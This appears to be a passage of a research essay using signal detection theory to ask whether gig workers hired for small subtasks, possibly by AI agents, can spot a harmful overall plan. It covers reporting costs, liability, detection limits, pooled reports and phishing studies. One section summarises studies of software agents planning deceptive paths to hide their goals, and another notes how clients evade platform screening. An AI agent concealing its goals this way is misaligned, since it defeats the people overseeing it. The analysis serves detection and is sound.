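When β* is 1, the criterion lies halfway between the two curves. It moves up as harmful tasks become rarer or the consequences of false alarms become worse.

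If d′ is 1, one task in a hundred is harmful, and correct decisions carry no penalty, the best criterion depends only on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

| Cost of a miss | β* | Criterion (k*) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times that of a false alarm | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 20 times that of a false alarm | 4.95 | 2.10 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| The same as a false alarm | 99 | 5.10 | 0.00002 | 0.0000002 |

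The top row might represent society's view, since a burglary does far more damage than a few awkward questions to a delivery firm. The bottom row might represent the photographer's, if a burglary would hurt her no more than a mistaken complaint. She would then report about 2 in every 100,000 harmful tasks. A researcher who counted only reports would conclude that she couldn't recognise harm at all, although her evidence is just as good as in the top row.

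Society bears the harm from this difference. Of 10,000 tasks, 100 are harmful. With the criterion in the top row, workers miss about 31 of them and raise about 3,055 false alarms. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does 99, the total is about 6,110 units. With the criterion in the bottom row, workers miss almost all 100, and the total is 9,900 units.

Better evidence would make some reports worthwhile. If d′ were 2.12 instead of 1, and a miss were still as bad for the photographer as a false alarm, her hit rate would be about 13%. The cost of speaking up therefore affects reporting most when the signs of harm are faint.

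People would probably report somewhat more often than is optimal under the formula. Kaivanto cites earlier experiments in which changing the payoffs moved people's criteria less than changing the base rate did.

### When being right costs as much as saying nothing

The formula assumes that a miss costs more than a correct report, which may not be true for the person reporting. Suppose the photographer earns $60 for the week and loses it if she reports her client. If she stays silent and he is a burglar, she has a one-in-twenty chance of legal trouble that would cost her $1,000, or $50 on average. Even if she were certain that he was a burglar, silence would be $10 cheaper than reporting him. If the two costs were equal, she would be indifferent when certain, and any doubt would make silence cheaper.

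She may also care about the people in the building, which makes a miss worse for her. But this changes her decision only if a report would help them. If the platform ignores her, the burglary happens anyway, and her concern for the victims makes a hit worse by the same amount as a miss. Expecting to be ignored can therefore keep someone from reporting as effectively as fear of punishment.

A platform could refund lost pay, but the result would depend on which reports qualified. Suppose it refunded $59 of the $60, with d′ and the base rate still at 1 and 0.01:

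| Policy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only for reports that prove correct | below 0.00001 | practically 0 |
| Refund for every report, right or wrong | 0.42 | 0.11 |

Refunding only correct reports hardly helps, because harmful tasks are so rare that a worker with weak evidence expects to be wrong. Kaivanto suggests partly reimbursing employees for the delay and inconvenience of reporting an email that turns out to be genuine. But refunding every report would be expensive. In this example, the platform would pay about $1,650 for each harmful task reported, even if nobody abused the scheme by reporting clients they didn't suspect.

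### A bias towards silence

The calculations so far assume that people weigh costs in proportion to their size. Kaivanto rederived the criterion using *prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, each additional dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. With the standard estimate, a loss 99 times as large feels only about 57 times as bad (99 to the power of 0.88). This makes a miss seem less serious relative to a false alarm, so people adopt a stricter criterion.

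Prospect theory also includes *loss aversion*, people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Loss aversion cancels out here because every outcome is a loss, so the same multiplier applies to all of them. People's tendency to overweight small probabilities also cancels out in the simplified version of the theory that Kaivanto uses for the main results.

The same adjustment to the earlier examples gives these rates:

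| Cost of a miss | Hit rate, costs in proportion | Hit rate, prospect theory | False-alarm rate, prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times that of a false alarm | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 20 times that of a false alarm | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| The same as a false alarm | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.0000002 |

Even a photographer who fully shared society's view of the costs would miss about half of the harmful tasks instead of a third.

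Kaivanto then simulated an office of 100 employees who each received 250 emails a week for three weeks, including one targeted phishing email each week. A miss cost 20 units, a correct alarm 0.5 and a false alarm 0.25. Alarms had a cost because security staff had to investigate them, and correct alarms led to more disruptive investigations. On average, 14.0 employees fell for a phishing email when they weighed costs in proportion, and 19.7 did under prospect theory. The number rose to 23.9 when attackers sometimes found a ploy that suited its target well enough to reduce d′ from 3 to 0.5.

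Kaivanto deliberately built the model without any conflict between the employees' costs and the employer's, so such a conflict would add to this bias. Kaivanto also chose the settings partly to make the differences easy to see. The simulation therefore shows the direction of the effect, but its size in a real office could be quite different.

The results also depended heavily on how common the employees believed malicious emails were. In the main simulation, they expected one in 50 emails to be malicious, although the true figure was one in 250. When they expected the true figure, all 100 employees fell victim in 26.8% of the simulated campaigns, because they were so reluctant to judge an email malicious that a well-chosen ploy could get past everyone. A photographer who correctly believes that burglars rarely post photography jobs could stay silent for the same reason.

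People don't always weigh the downsides of speaking up. In *Many phish in the C*, Embrey and Kaivanto (2022) argue that a single fixed decision rule is too simple, because the same person may deliberate over one email, click impulsively on another and open a third out of habit. A worker who accepts photography jobs routinely may never compare the downsides of reporting with those of staying silent. Reducing the downsides of reporting would do little to change her behavior unless something first made her stop and think.

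### What workers stand to lose

On Mechanical Turk, a client could reject finished work without paying for it, keep the work, and ignore the worker's questions. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed 1,092 comments that 391 American workers made about the site's 2012 terms, and 437 concerned rejection. A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which clients used to decide who could take later jobs. Asking a client an awkward question could therefore put future work at risk, as well as the five cents or five dollars the task paid.

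The workers protected themselves by avoiding clients who were unfamiliar or had a bad reputation, choosing clearly described tasks, and warning one another on outside websites. A worker who suspected a client might therefore skip the job or post on a workers' forum without telling the client or the platform.

Drivers and couriers can lose access to their work altogether. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas. Of these, 65 said they were fearful or very fearful of "deactivation", in which a platform shuts a worker's account temporarily or permanently. Forty had experienced it, and nearly half of those said the platform had eventually cleared them of wrongdoing. The sample was not random, so these proportions may not hold for other workers. The survey also didn't ask whether anyone had lost an account for reporting a customer. Still, the fear of losing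 an account could discourage workers from drawing attention to themselves.

Reporting can also seem pointless. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (2026) describes Agnes Mwongera, a Nairobi driver who said that a passenger had assaulted her and that her company never responded to her report. If a company doesn't answer a worker who reports being assaulted, she has little reason to expect it to act on a suspicion about somebody else's entrance photographs.

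Researchers who study why ordinary employees stay silent also tend to cite fear of retaliation and a sense that speaking up is futile. But the photographer's situation is only loosely similar to a whistleblower's. Whistleblowers usually know their organisation and have seen evidence of wrongdoing, while she has only the listing and her doubt about it. She has no permanent job to lose, but the client she accuses may control her pay, as on RentAHuman.

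A new treaty may eventually reduce some of these risks. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted it in June 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires countries to give workers access to a written explanation and a review when an automated system closes their account. Countries must also prohibit closures on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

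The convention gives workers the right to leave a situation they reasonably believe puts their own life or health in imminent and serious danger. It gives no such right to a worker who believes a task endangers someone else. The photographer would have to rely on the convention's general rules, or on existing national laws that protect people who report crimes. The convention binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it cannot apply anywhere before mid-2027.

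### Higher pay, fewer refusals

If refusing a job means losing the pay, higher pay makes refusal more expensive. Lasecki and colleagues tested this in their 2015 follow-up to the credit card experiment. About a third of the workers were willing to give potentially sensitive information, and raising the pay could double that share.

The extra money almost certainly didn't make the information look less sensitive. But a researcher who counted every refusal as detection would see the hit rate fall from about two-thirds to one-third. That is below the false-alarm rate of 38%, the share of workers in the original experiment who failed to return the obviously fake card, so d′ would be negative, as if people found harmless tasks more suspicious than harmful ones. A valid comparison needs a harmless task with the same pay, because higher pay should also persuade more people to finish harmless work.

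Some people also risk their own property for very little money. Christin and colleagues paid home users to download and run a program without telling them what it did, according to the study's abstract in Schneier's post *Paying People to Infect their Computers*. The program was harmless, but the users had no way of knowing that. For a payment of one cent, 22% of those who viewed the task ran it, despite the standard security advice never to run such programs. A malicious program would have harmed the users themselves, whereas the photographer's silence would mostly harm strangers.

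The researchers couldn't tell from these decisions how many users had worried about the program and run it anyway. The program was also harmless, so the 22% is not a miss rate. To separate suspicion from willingness to run the program, they would have had to ask users what they thought it did.

### The legal cost of knowing

Knowing the harmful purpose of a task can make a person legally liable for doing it. Krook, writing mainly about UK law, explains that someone whom a criminal uses without their knowledge is an "innocent agent". In an old English case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child without knowing it was poisoned. The child died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife. A photographer who does not know that her pictures are for a burglar would also normally be innocent, and the burglar would be responsible.

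In a 1950 case, Lord Goddard held that a person who helps with a crime "must at least know the essential matters" of it before a court can convict them. A vague feeling that a client is odd is presumably not enough. But Krook warns that a "don't ask questions" approach may meet the law's requirement of a guilty mind. Lawyers use the term *wilful blindness* for suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirmation.

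This puts the photographer in an awkward position once she begins to wonder what the pictures are for. If she asks the client, he may reassure her, but he may also tell her something that makes her an accomplice if she carries on. If she keeps working without asking, a court might call that wilful blindness. Her safest choice may be to make an excuse and leave, but then she loses the pay and doesn't alert anyone to the burglar.

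The law can therefore affect sensitivity (d′) as well as the criterion. Someone who avoids asking questions has less evidence for telling a burglar from a delivery firm. Her measured sensitivity would be lower, even if she would have recognised a suspicious answer immediately.

Krook also points out that when nobody can trace the person behind an AI agent, the hired worker may be the only human the police can identify. The police may then have a strong incentive to hold that worker responsible. Krook nevertheless proposes making workers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent or knowledge, where the risks of working for AI agents are common knowledge. Krook also expects that courts may come to require workers to take reasonable care over suspicious instructions, such as a request to accept a huge transfer of money.

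Such rules would make misses more expensive for workers but might not produce many reports. In the $60 photography job, increasing the expected legal cost of a miss from $50 to $500 would raise the hit rate only to about 2%. Refunding most of the lost pay for every report raised it to 42%. Stricter liability would also give workers who had already finished a suspicious job another reason not to admit they had suspected anything.

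### Measuring what people think and what they say

That reluctance is a problem for researchers too. A worker who writes on a survey, "I thought it might be for a burglary, but I took the pictures anyway," may feel that she is confessing. To measure private suspicion, researchers need to make it safe to answer honestly or give people a reason to do so.

Keeping names off the questionnaire helps, especially if the researchers ask after the worker has been paid and keep the answers from the client and the platform. *Randomised response* offers stronger protection. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals nothing certain about any individual, but researchers can still estimate the share who were suspicious:

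share suspicious = 2 × (share answering "yes") − 1

If 40 people in 100 suspected the burglar, about 70 would answer "yes", and the formula would give the correct 40%. The random answers make the estimate less precise, so the researchers would need about 3.5 times as many people to get the same precision as a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

Researchers can also pay for accuracy, because they know which tasks are harmful. Suppose they ask each person for the probability, r, that the task served a harmful plan. They pay $1 × [1 − (1 − r)²] if it did and $1 × (1 − r²) if it didn't. Under this rule, a person maximises her average payment by reporting her real belief. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% earns 84 cents on average by answering 20%, and 80 cents by answering zero. A four-cent difference won't outweigh a fear of prosecution, so the reward can't replace anonymity.

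Both methods prompt people to think of a harmful plan, so researchers have to ask the same question after matched harmless tasks. They should wait to ask it until people have had a chance to speak up unprompted.

To measure whether workers voice suspicion, a study should give them the same ways to complain as on a real marketplace, such as messaging the client or reporting the listing, and the same reasons to hesitate. If the study guarantees their pay whatever they do, or puts a large "report" button beside every task, they may report suspicions that they would keep to themselves at work. Researchers should also record declined jobs and warnings to other workers, separately from complaints.

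The gap between private and voiced suspicion is itself a result. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 people suspected the burglar but only 12 complained. d′ was nearly the same for both measures, while c rose from 0.55 for suspecting to 1.46 for complaining. In the equal-width model, the likelihood ratio at the criterion is exp(c × d′), which is about 1.4 for suspecting and 2.3 for complaining. People therefore needed evidence about 1.7 times as strong to complain as to suspect.

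A modest difference in the evidence required can thus reduce reports by more than two-thirds when the evidence is weak. If people set their criteria according to the formula, 1.7 is also how much the balance of costs has shifted against speaking up. The shift is larger if they respond less to costs than the formula implies.

Researchers could test whether fear of losing pay explains the gap by guaranteeing payment to a random half of the workers, whether or not they complain, and letting the client decide whether to pay the rest. If it does, the guarantee should increase complaints about both the burglar and the delivery firm while d′ stays about the same. If complaints hardly change, workers may be keeping quiet for another reason, such as fear of a bad rating or doubt that anyone would act on their complaints.

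## Does a single subtask contain enough evidence to be detected?

Guaranteed pay may lead workers to report suspicions they would otherwise keep to themselves, but it can't give them evidence. The photographer has only the listing, the pay and the client's messages to judge by. If burglars send every possible combination of these exactly as often as delivery firms do, she will suspect the same share of both, so her hit rate will equal her false-alarm rate whatever rule she follows. Training can't help, because there is no difference for her to learn, and a reward for reporting would raise both rates equally.

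Burglars and delivery firms probably send at least slightly different messages. The size of that difference limits how well anyone can tell the two groups apart, and researchers can calculate the limit if they know how often each group sends each message.

### The largest possible gap

Suppose the photographer's only clue is what the client writes about the purpose of the job, and that there are three possibilities.

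| What the client does | Burglars | Delivery firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason for the pictures | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Gives no reason | 0.40 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| Asks her to keep the job secret | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 |

If she suspects only clients who ask for secrecy, her hit rate is 0.20 and her false-alarm rate is 0.05, a gap of 0.15. If she also suspects clients who give no reason, the rates rise to 0.60 and 0.40, and the gap widens to 0.20. If she suspects everyone, both rates are 1 and the gap is 0. No rule can produce a gap larger than 0.20, because the second rule suspects every message that burglars send more often than delivery firms do, and no others.

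Statisticians call this largest gap the *total variation distance* (TV) between the two distributions. It is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs: (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15)/2 = 0.20. For any set of tasks and any way of judging them,

H − F ≤ TV

TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when harmful and harmless directors never send the same thing. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), a paper on telling AI-generated images from real ones, derives the bound from Le Cam's lemma, under which the lowest achievable sum of the false-alarm and miss rates is 1 − TV. In the photographer's case, that sum is 0.40 + 0.40, or 0.80.

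Group A also had a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40, which give a d′ of only 0.51. If these three messages were the only evidence its members had, they used it as well as anyone could.

Group B's hit rate of 0.30 and false-alarm rate of 0.10 have the same gap of 0.20, but these messages alone could not produce those rates. At a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the highest possible hit rate is about 0.26, so Group B must have had other evidence. The bound limits the gap between the two rates, but it doesn't give the whole ROC curve.

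Burglars ask for secrecy four times as often as delivery firms do, and no other message is as strong a sign of burglary, so no alarm based on these messages can multiply the odds of a burglary by more than 4. If one task in 1,000 were harmful, at least 99.6% of alarms would be false, however skilled the photographer was.

A similar bound applies to the AUC. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) shows that no detector's AUC can exceed

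½ + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.20, the bound is 0.68. The paper constructs a case that reaches it, in which AI-generated text includes passages that a human would never write. The photographer has no such giveaway, because delivery firms sometimes send all three messages, and her best possible AUC is about 0.63.

More evidence raises the ceiling on detection. If each client wrote to her twice, choosing what to write independently each time, TV would rise from 0.20 to 0.30. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses this effect to argue that detection becomes easier with more samples, even when each reveals little. By its calculation, 100 independent samples with a TV of 0.20 each would have a combined TV of at least 0.73. But a client who has given a false reason once will probably repeat it, so a second message may add almost nothing.

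### Where the evidence might be

Researchers have to record each possible clue in both harmful and harmless tasks, because only a difference in how often it occurs is evidence.

| Possible clue | What researchers can record | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Odd secrecy | Whether the client asks the worker not to discuss the job | An unannounced product |
| Mismatched pay | The pay compared with the usual rate for similar work | An urgent job |
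| Unusual timing | How exact the required times are, and how soon the work is due | A delivery schedule |
| Refusal to explain | Whether the client answers a question about the purpose | A busy client |

A worker who looked only for high pay as a sign of harm would have missed most of the jobs that Mehta and Deshkumar considered abusive in their sample of RentAHuman listings. The median price across the sample was $25, but it was $10 for listings they classed as reconnaissance and $13 for those they classed as account fraud. Only impersonation at work and help with one-time passwords paid conspicuously more.

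Timing may matter less than what the client asks for. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) reports an experiment in which people trying to work out someone's goal relied mainly on that person's actions and less on how long the actions took. A request for pictures of the alarm box would probably worry the photographer more than a request for pictures taken at exactly eight.

Harmful directors who know about the clues can also remove them. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a sophisticated client could evade their screening rules by rewording a request for accounts, keeping messages on the platform, or splitting one large order into several small ones. If the burglars in the example gave a reason as often as delivery firms did, and asked for secrecy as rarely, TV would fall to zero.

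Asking the client a question can add evidence, because a delivery firm can easily name the van route, while a burglar has to invent one. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, supports this approach. It concludes that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and fail mainly because the cues are weak. It recommends making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently, rather than teaching people which cues to look for. For the photographer, a well-chosen question could raise the best accuracy she could reach, whereas a lesson on reading listings could only bring her closer to the existing limit.

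### Comparing people with the best possible judge

Researchers can measure how close people come to the ceiling by comparing them with an *ideal observer*, a hypothetical judge who has the same evidence and uses it as well as possible. The ideal observer knows how often harmful and harmless directors send each message and ranks the messages from highest to lowest likelihood ratio. In the photographer's example, asking for secrecy has a ratio of 4, giving no reason has a ratio of 1.14, and giving a reason has a ratio of 0.67. Raising alarms in that order gives the highest possible hit rate at every false-alarm rate.

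Vision researchers have long used this comparison. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* explains that it controls for how much relevant information the images contain. The usual measure is *efficiency*, which *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* defines as the square of the ratio between human and ideal d′:

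efficiency = (human d′ / ideal d′)²

Suppose workers have a d′ of 0.5. If the ideal observer's d′ is also 0.5, the workers' efficiency is 100%, and only better evidence would help them. If the ideal observer's d′ is 2, their efficiency is about 6%, so the tasks contain plenty of evidence that they aren't using, perhaps because they didn't notice it or didn't know what it meant. The workers' hit and false-alarm rates could be identical whether the ideal observer's d′ is 0.5 or 2.

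Nobody knows the probabilities that an ideal observer would need to judge real job listings. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the tasks themselves and fixing how often each clue appears, for example by including a request for secrecy in 20% of harmful tasks and 5% of harmless ones. They can then calculate the ideal observer's performance exactly. Such an experiment measures how well people use the planted clues, but not how many clues real harmful tasks contain.

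Alternatively, researchers can train a statistical model on tasks whose purpose they know and test it on new ones. If the model classifies the new tasks more accurately than people do, the tasks must contain evidence that people failed to use. If it does no better than chance, the tasks may lack evidence, or the model may have failed to detect it.

In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) used models of this kind as a benchmark for lie detection. They combined results from 144 groups of liars and truth-tellers and estimated that models using several cues would classify about 68% of new statements correctly, compared with about 54% for people. If the two kinds of error are equally common, these accuracies correspond to d′ values of 0.93 and 0.20, which would put people's efficiency at about 5% of the models'.

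(A figure of 0.40 in *Accuracy of deception judgments* looks like a higher d′ for people, but it measures average accuracy relative to how much judges differ from one another.)

Hartwig and Bond acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to people. The models learned from many statements made in similar situations, along with the correct answers, while a person usually hears one statement without knowing how liars in that situation behave. The photographer is in the same position with her client. Even the models got about a third of statements wrong, so weak evidence limits them too.

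### Guessing where an agent is going

Unlike a liar, a director with a concealed purpose may reveal only a sequence of actions, with no statement for anyone to question. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) measured how well people infer a hidden goal from actions. In its experiment, 69 Mechanical Turk workers saw part of a software agent's path across a map with three or five possible destinations. They estimated how likely each destination was, knowing that the agent might be hiding the true one. Each worker judged 38 randomly chosen images, which showed the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a path.

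Some paths came from an honest agent that took the best route. Others came from an agent that chose moves consistent with several destinations, or from agents that mixed progress towards the goal with moves that made little sense for any destination.

The workers' accuracy was close to random after they had seen a quarter of the path. It improved as they saw more, although the deceptive agents generally remained harder to read. A subtask, like that first quarter, shows only a small part of a plan, and even the start of an honest path can fit several destinations.

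Missing information doesn't explain all the workers' errors. Liu and colleagues also tested an algorithm that compared each path with the best route to every destination, on the assumption that the agent was honest. It was more accurate overall than the workers, even on the honest agent's paths. An ideal observer would also account for possible deception, so it would have done at least as well as the algorithm. The workers had little incentive to be accurate, since they received $4 for finishing, so greater effort might have closed some of the gap.

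Early on, the workers also tended to rate a wrong destination as more likely than the true one, even when the agent was honest. Liu and colleagues suggest that the warning about deception made them suspicious. But guessing could produce the same result, because the measure compares the true destination with whichever wrong one they rated highest. Someone who picks one of three destinations at random will favour a wrong one two times out of three. A comparison group without the warning would have helped separate suspicion from guessing.

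How an agent hides its goal affects how long people are misled. In a user study in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), two methods of planning a deceptive path led people to predict the wrong goal until about halfway along it, while a third revealed the true goal after a quarter.

Hiding a goal also takes extra effort or money. In some of Liu and colleagues' tests, the most erratic agent travelled more than four times as far as the honest one. A burglar could hide his interest in one entrance by ordering pictures of twenty, but he would have to pay for all of them.

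The workers also had a list of possible destinations that included the right one, whereas the photographer has no list of possible plans.

### When several people each see a piece

A plan that uses ten people gives ten chances of detection. If someone collects their judgements and weights each according to its d′, the combined sensitivity is

d′ of the group = √(d′₁² + d′₂² + … + d′ₙ²)

Ten people with a d′ of 0.5 each would have a combined d′ of 1.58. Adding up their suspicion puts the averages for harmful and harmless plans 5 apart instead of 0.5. The standard deviation grows only by a factor of √10, or about 3.16, because some of their errors cancel out. Dividing 5 by 3.16 gives 1.58.

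This calculation assumes that their errors are independent, which they won't be if the same curt message worries all ten. When every pair of judgements has a correlation of ρ among harmful plans, and the same correlation among harmless ones, the formula for n equally sensitive people becomes

d′ of the group = d′ × √(n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

| People | Group d′ if errors are independent | Group d′ if ρ is 0.3 |
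|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 0.90 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten people reach only 0.82, and adding more people could never raise this above 0.91. Three people whose errors are independent do better than those ten.

People's judgements are likely to be highly correlated when everyone reads the same listing. Pooling them reduces the effect of individual errors, such as those due to tiredness or haste, but the group still can't do better than an ideal observer who reads that listing. People with different subtasks can collectively have much more evidence.

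Subtasks can be evidence together even when none of them is evidence by itself. Suppose that 10% of burglars and 10% of harmless clients order pictures of a building's entrance, and that 10% of each also hire someone to find out when its security guard goes home. Neither job alone is evidence of a burglary. But if 9% of burglars order both jobs and only 1% of harmless clients do, the combination multiplies the odds of a burglary by 9. The square-root formula would give a combined d′ of zero here, because each job's d′ is zero.

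Mehta and Deshkumar describe a similar scheme, in which one worker creates verified accounts and another poses as the accounts' owner in professional settings. The two workers don't need to know of each other, so neither can work out the whole scheme.

### How many reports should count as an alarm?

A platform could investigate as soon as any one person reports a client. Suppose ten people work for the same client, and each has a hit rate of 0.20 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, as the photographer would if she reported only requests for secrecy. If their reports are independent, the chance that at least one person reports the client is 1 − 0.80¹⁰, or 0.89, if the client is a burglar, and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 0.40, if it is a delivery firm.

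The group catches far more burglars than one person would, but each alarm is weaker evidence. A single worker's report multiplies the odds of a burglary by 4, while an alarm under the "any one person" rule multiplies them by only 2.2. Requiring more reports changes the balance:

| Reports required out of ten | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | H/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
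| 3 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 28 |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.006 | 0.000003 | about 2,300 |

Requiring three reports gives the group more hits and fewer false alarms than any one member has. A majority vote would miss more than 99% of burglars.

Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, explain how to choose the number of reports to require. In a large group, both rates improve if the required share of reports lies between the individual false-alarm rate (here 5%) and the individual hit rate (here 20%). With 100 workers and 12 reports required, the hit rate would be about 99% and the false-alarm rate about 0.4%. Ten people are too few to apply this rule precisely, since a single report is already 10% of the group.

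Radiologists' judgements show that the approach can work in practice. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* pooled the decisions of up to 15 radiologists, whose average hit rate was 0.762 and average false-alarm rate 0.336. The researchers used half of the mammograms to choose what share of the radiologists had to raise an alarm for the group to raise one, then tested that share on the other half. Depending on the share, pooling could raise the hit rate, lower the false-alarm rate or improve overall accuracy. However, these radiologists were all looking for the same disease in the same images, while ten workers with different subtasks may have ten different worries or none.

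Pooling also requires someone who sees all the reports and can tell that they concern the same plan. Workers usually can't do this, and a complaint to the client goes to someone who already knows the purpose. A platform is better placed, but it may not recognise that several jobs belong together. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, one account posted 20 listings under three display names, with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. A worker who opened one listing would have seen one name and one job, while the platform could have linked all 20 through the account. The automated system behind the calls to a public library used two API keys, so a search for either key would have found only part of its work. If a burglar hired the photographer on one site and someone to watch the guard on another, neither site would have a record of both jobs.

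## How well do people do in comparable tasks, and does training help?

Phishing emails are more like harmful subtasks than any other messages researchers have tested on many people. The sender asks for something ordinary, such as opening an invoice or confirming a delivery address, and hides a harmful purpose. Phishing studies usually include genuine emails, so they yield false-alarm rates as well as hit rates.

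### "Is it phishing?" and "What would you do?"

Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, asked people two questions about the same emails. Participants imagined checking the inbox of Kelly Harmon, an employee of the fictional Soma Corporation. After seeing a cartoon about recognising phishing, they went through 19 phishing emails and 19 genuine ones in random order. They judged whether each email was phishing (detection) and chose what they would do with it (behaviour), with options including clicking the link, replying, deleting the email and reporting it as spam. They also stated how confident they were, and how bad the consequences would be if the email was phishing and they fell for it.

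In the first experiment, 152 Mechanical Turk workers answered both the detection and behaviour questions. The researchers varied which question came first and told only some of the workers what share of the emails were phishing. In the second experiment, they varied which of the two questions people answered. Performance differed between the two questions, but neither their order nor being told the share of phishing emails made a real difference.

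According to *Gone phishin'* (2016), Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the study, participants identified just over half of the phishing emails. Detection accuracy in the first experiment and a later replication averaged 67% across phishing and legitimate emails. If "just over half" means 54%, the false-alarm rate must have been about 20%, which gives a d′ of about 0.9 and a c of about 0.4. These values mean that participants could partly distinguish phishing from legitimate emails and needed fairly strong evidence before calling an email phishing.

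They were more careful about clicking than about judging the emails. They left about three-quarters of the phishing links unclicked, so they must have avoided some links in emails they took for genuine. The photographer's situation is the reverse, in that many people suspect and few complain. Ignoring an email has almost no consequences, so a slight doubt is enough, whereas reporting a client could cost her the week's pay. Like an unfinished five-cent job, an unclicked link is also weak evidence of suspicion, because plenty of people ignore genuine emails too.

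Canfield says in the university's summary that some participants caught the vast majority of the phishing emails only because they were "biased to think everything was a phishing attack". The participants most willing to treat emails as legitimate tended to be more confident and to expect milder consequences from a mistake. This fits the formula for the best criterion, which sets a stricter standard for calling an email phishing when a miss is less harmful. But a correlation can't show that the expected consequences made these participants more willing to treat emails as legitimate.

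One attention check unintentionally caused false alarms. It was an email telling participants to answer that it was *not* phishing. Many found this suspicious and marked it as phishing, so the researchers later dropped the check. The email was odd but harmless, like the job of standing in a Budapest square with a sign.

Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, separated belief from action in another way. They had 150 psychology students rate how malicious each of 40 emails seemed, from 0 to 100, and then choose whether to keep it, trash it or seek more information. Only trashing a genuine email counted as a false positive. Seeking more information resembles the photographer's question to her client, and counting it as a false positive for genuine emails would have raised the false-positive rate.

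Some students consistently missed phishing emails and some consistently trashed genuine ones (false positives), and Kleitman and colleagues treat these as two distinct tendencies. Perceived maliciousness, intelligence and confidence during the task helped to predict both. Knowledge of phishing helped to predict misses but did not significantly predict false positives. All the measures together explained about 54% of the variation in misses and 41% in false positives.

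### Does a laboratory score predict real behaviour?

Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave the email task to 98 members of the Security Behavior Observatory, a long-running study whose volunteers let researchers monitor their home computers. The participants' ability was similar to that of the earlier Mechanical Turk sample, and their scores correlated with their answers to a questionnaire about security habits. But the scores were unrelated to whether their computers held malicious software or files or had connected to malicious web addresses.

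This could mean that the laboratory task measures something people don't use at home. But the computer logs were a poor measure of whether people fell for phishing. About 90% of the volunteers had at least one malicious file, which left very few clean computers for comparison. Malicious files can also arrive by routes other than email, and people who installed more software were more likely to have one.

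*Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* used a more direct outcome, people's responses to simulated phishing emails at home. Its 182 participants, aged 18 to 90, each received 60 of these emails, two a day for 30 days, without being told that the emails were part of the study. The researchers recorded whether each person ever opened one, clicked a link or submitted information. Participants also rated 20 phishing and 20 safe emails on the short version of the Phishing Email Suspicion Test (S-PEST).

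People who discriminated better in the laboratory were less likely to fall for the emails at home, but the correlation was weak (−0.21), with the laboratory score accounting for about 4% of the variation in behaviour. Both measures worsened with age. The laboratory discrimination score fell by 0.008 a year, or about 0.4 between ages 20 and 70.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. If the true correlation were −0.21, a study of 98 people would fail to detect it nearly half the time. The behaviour measured at home also depends on both sensitivity and caution. Someone who rarely opens any email would look safe, and the study could not correct for this because it recorded responses only to the simulated phishing. A laboratory d′ for job listings would probably predict even less about a worker's behaviour on a marketplace, where pay and fear of a bad rating also matter.

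### Confidence is a poor guide

The 152 workers from 2016 and the 98 volunteers from 2017 were 85% confident on average, but only 67% of their answers were right. When they were 90–99% sure about a phishing email, they were right 56% of the time. Psychologists call how closely confidence matches accuracy *calibration*. They distinguish it from *resolution*, which is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones, and which was very poor among these participants.

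The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Participants averaged 0.26, but someone with the same accuracy who claimed to be 67% sure about every email would have scored 0.22.

Participants were also unaware of which emails were fooling them. The share who recognised a phishing email ranged from about 15% for the most deceptive to 85% for the most obvious, yet average confidence stayed between 80% and 90% for nearly every email. A worker's confidence in her report therefore gives a marketplace little extra information. A photographer hired by a burglar with a very ordinary-looking listing could be as sure of her judgement as one hired by an honest client.

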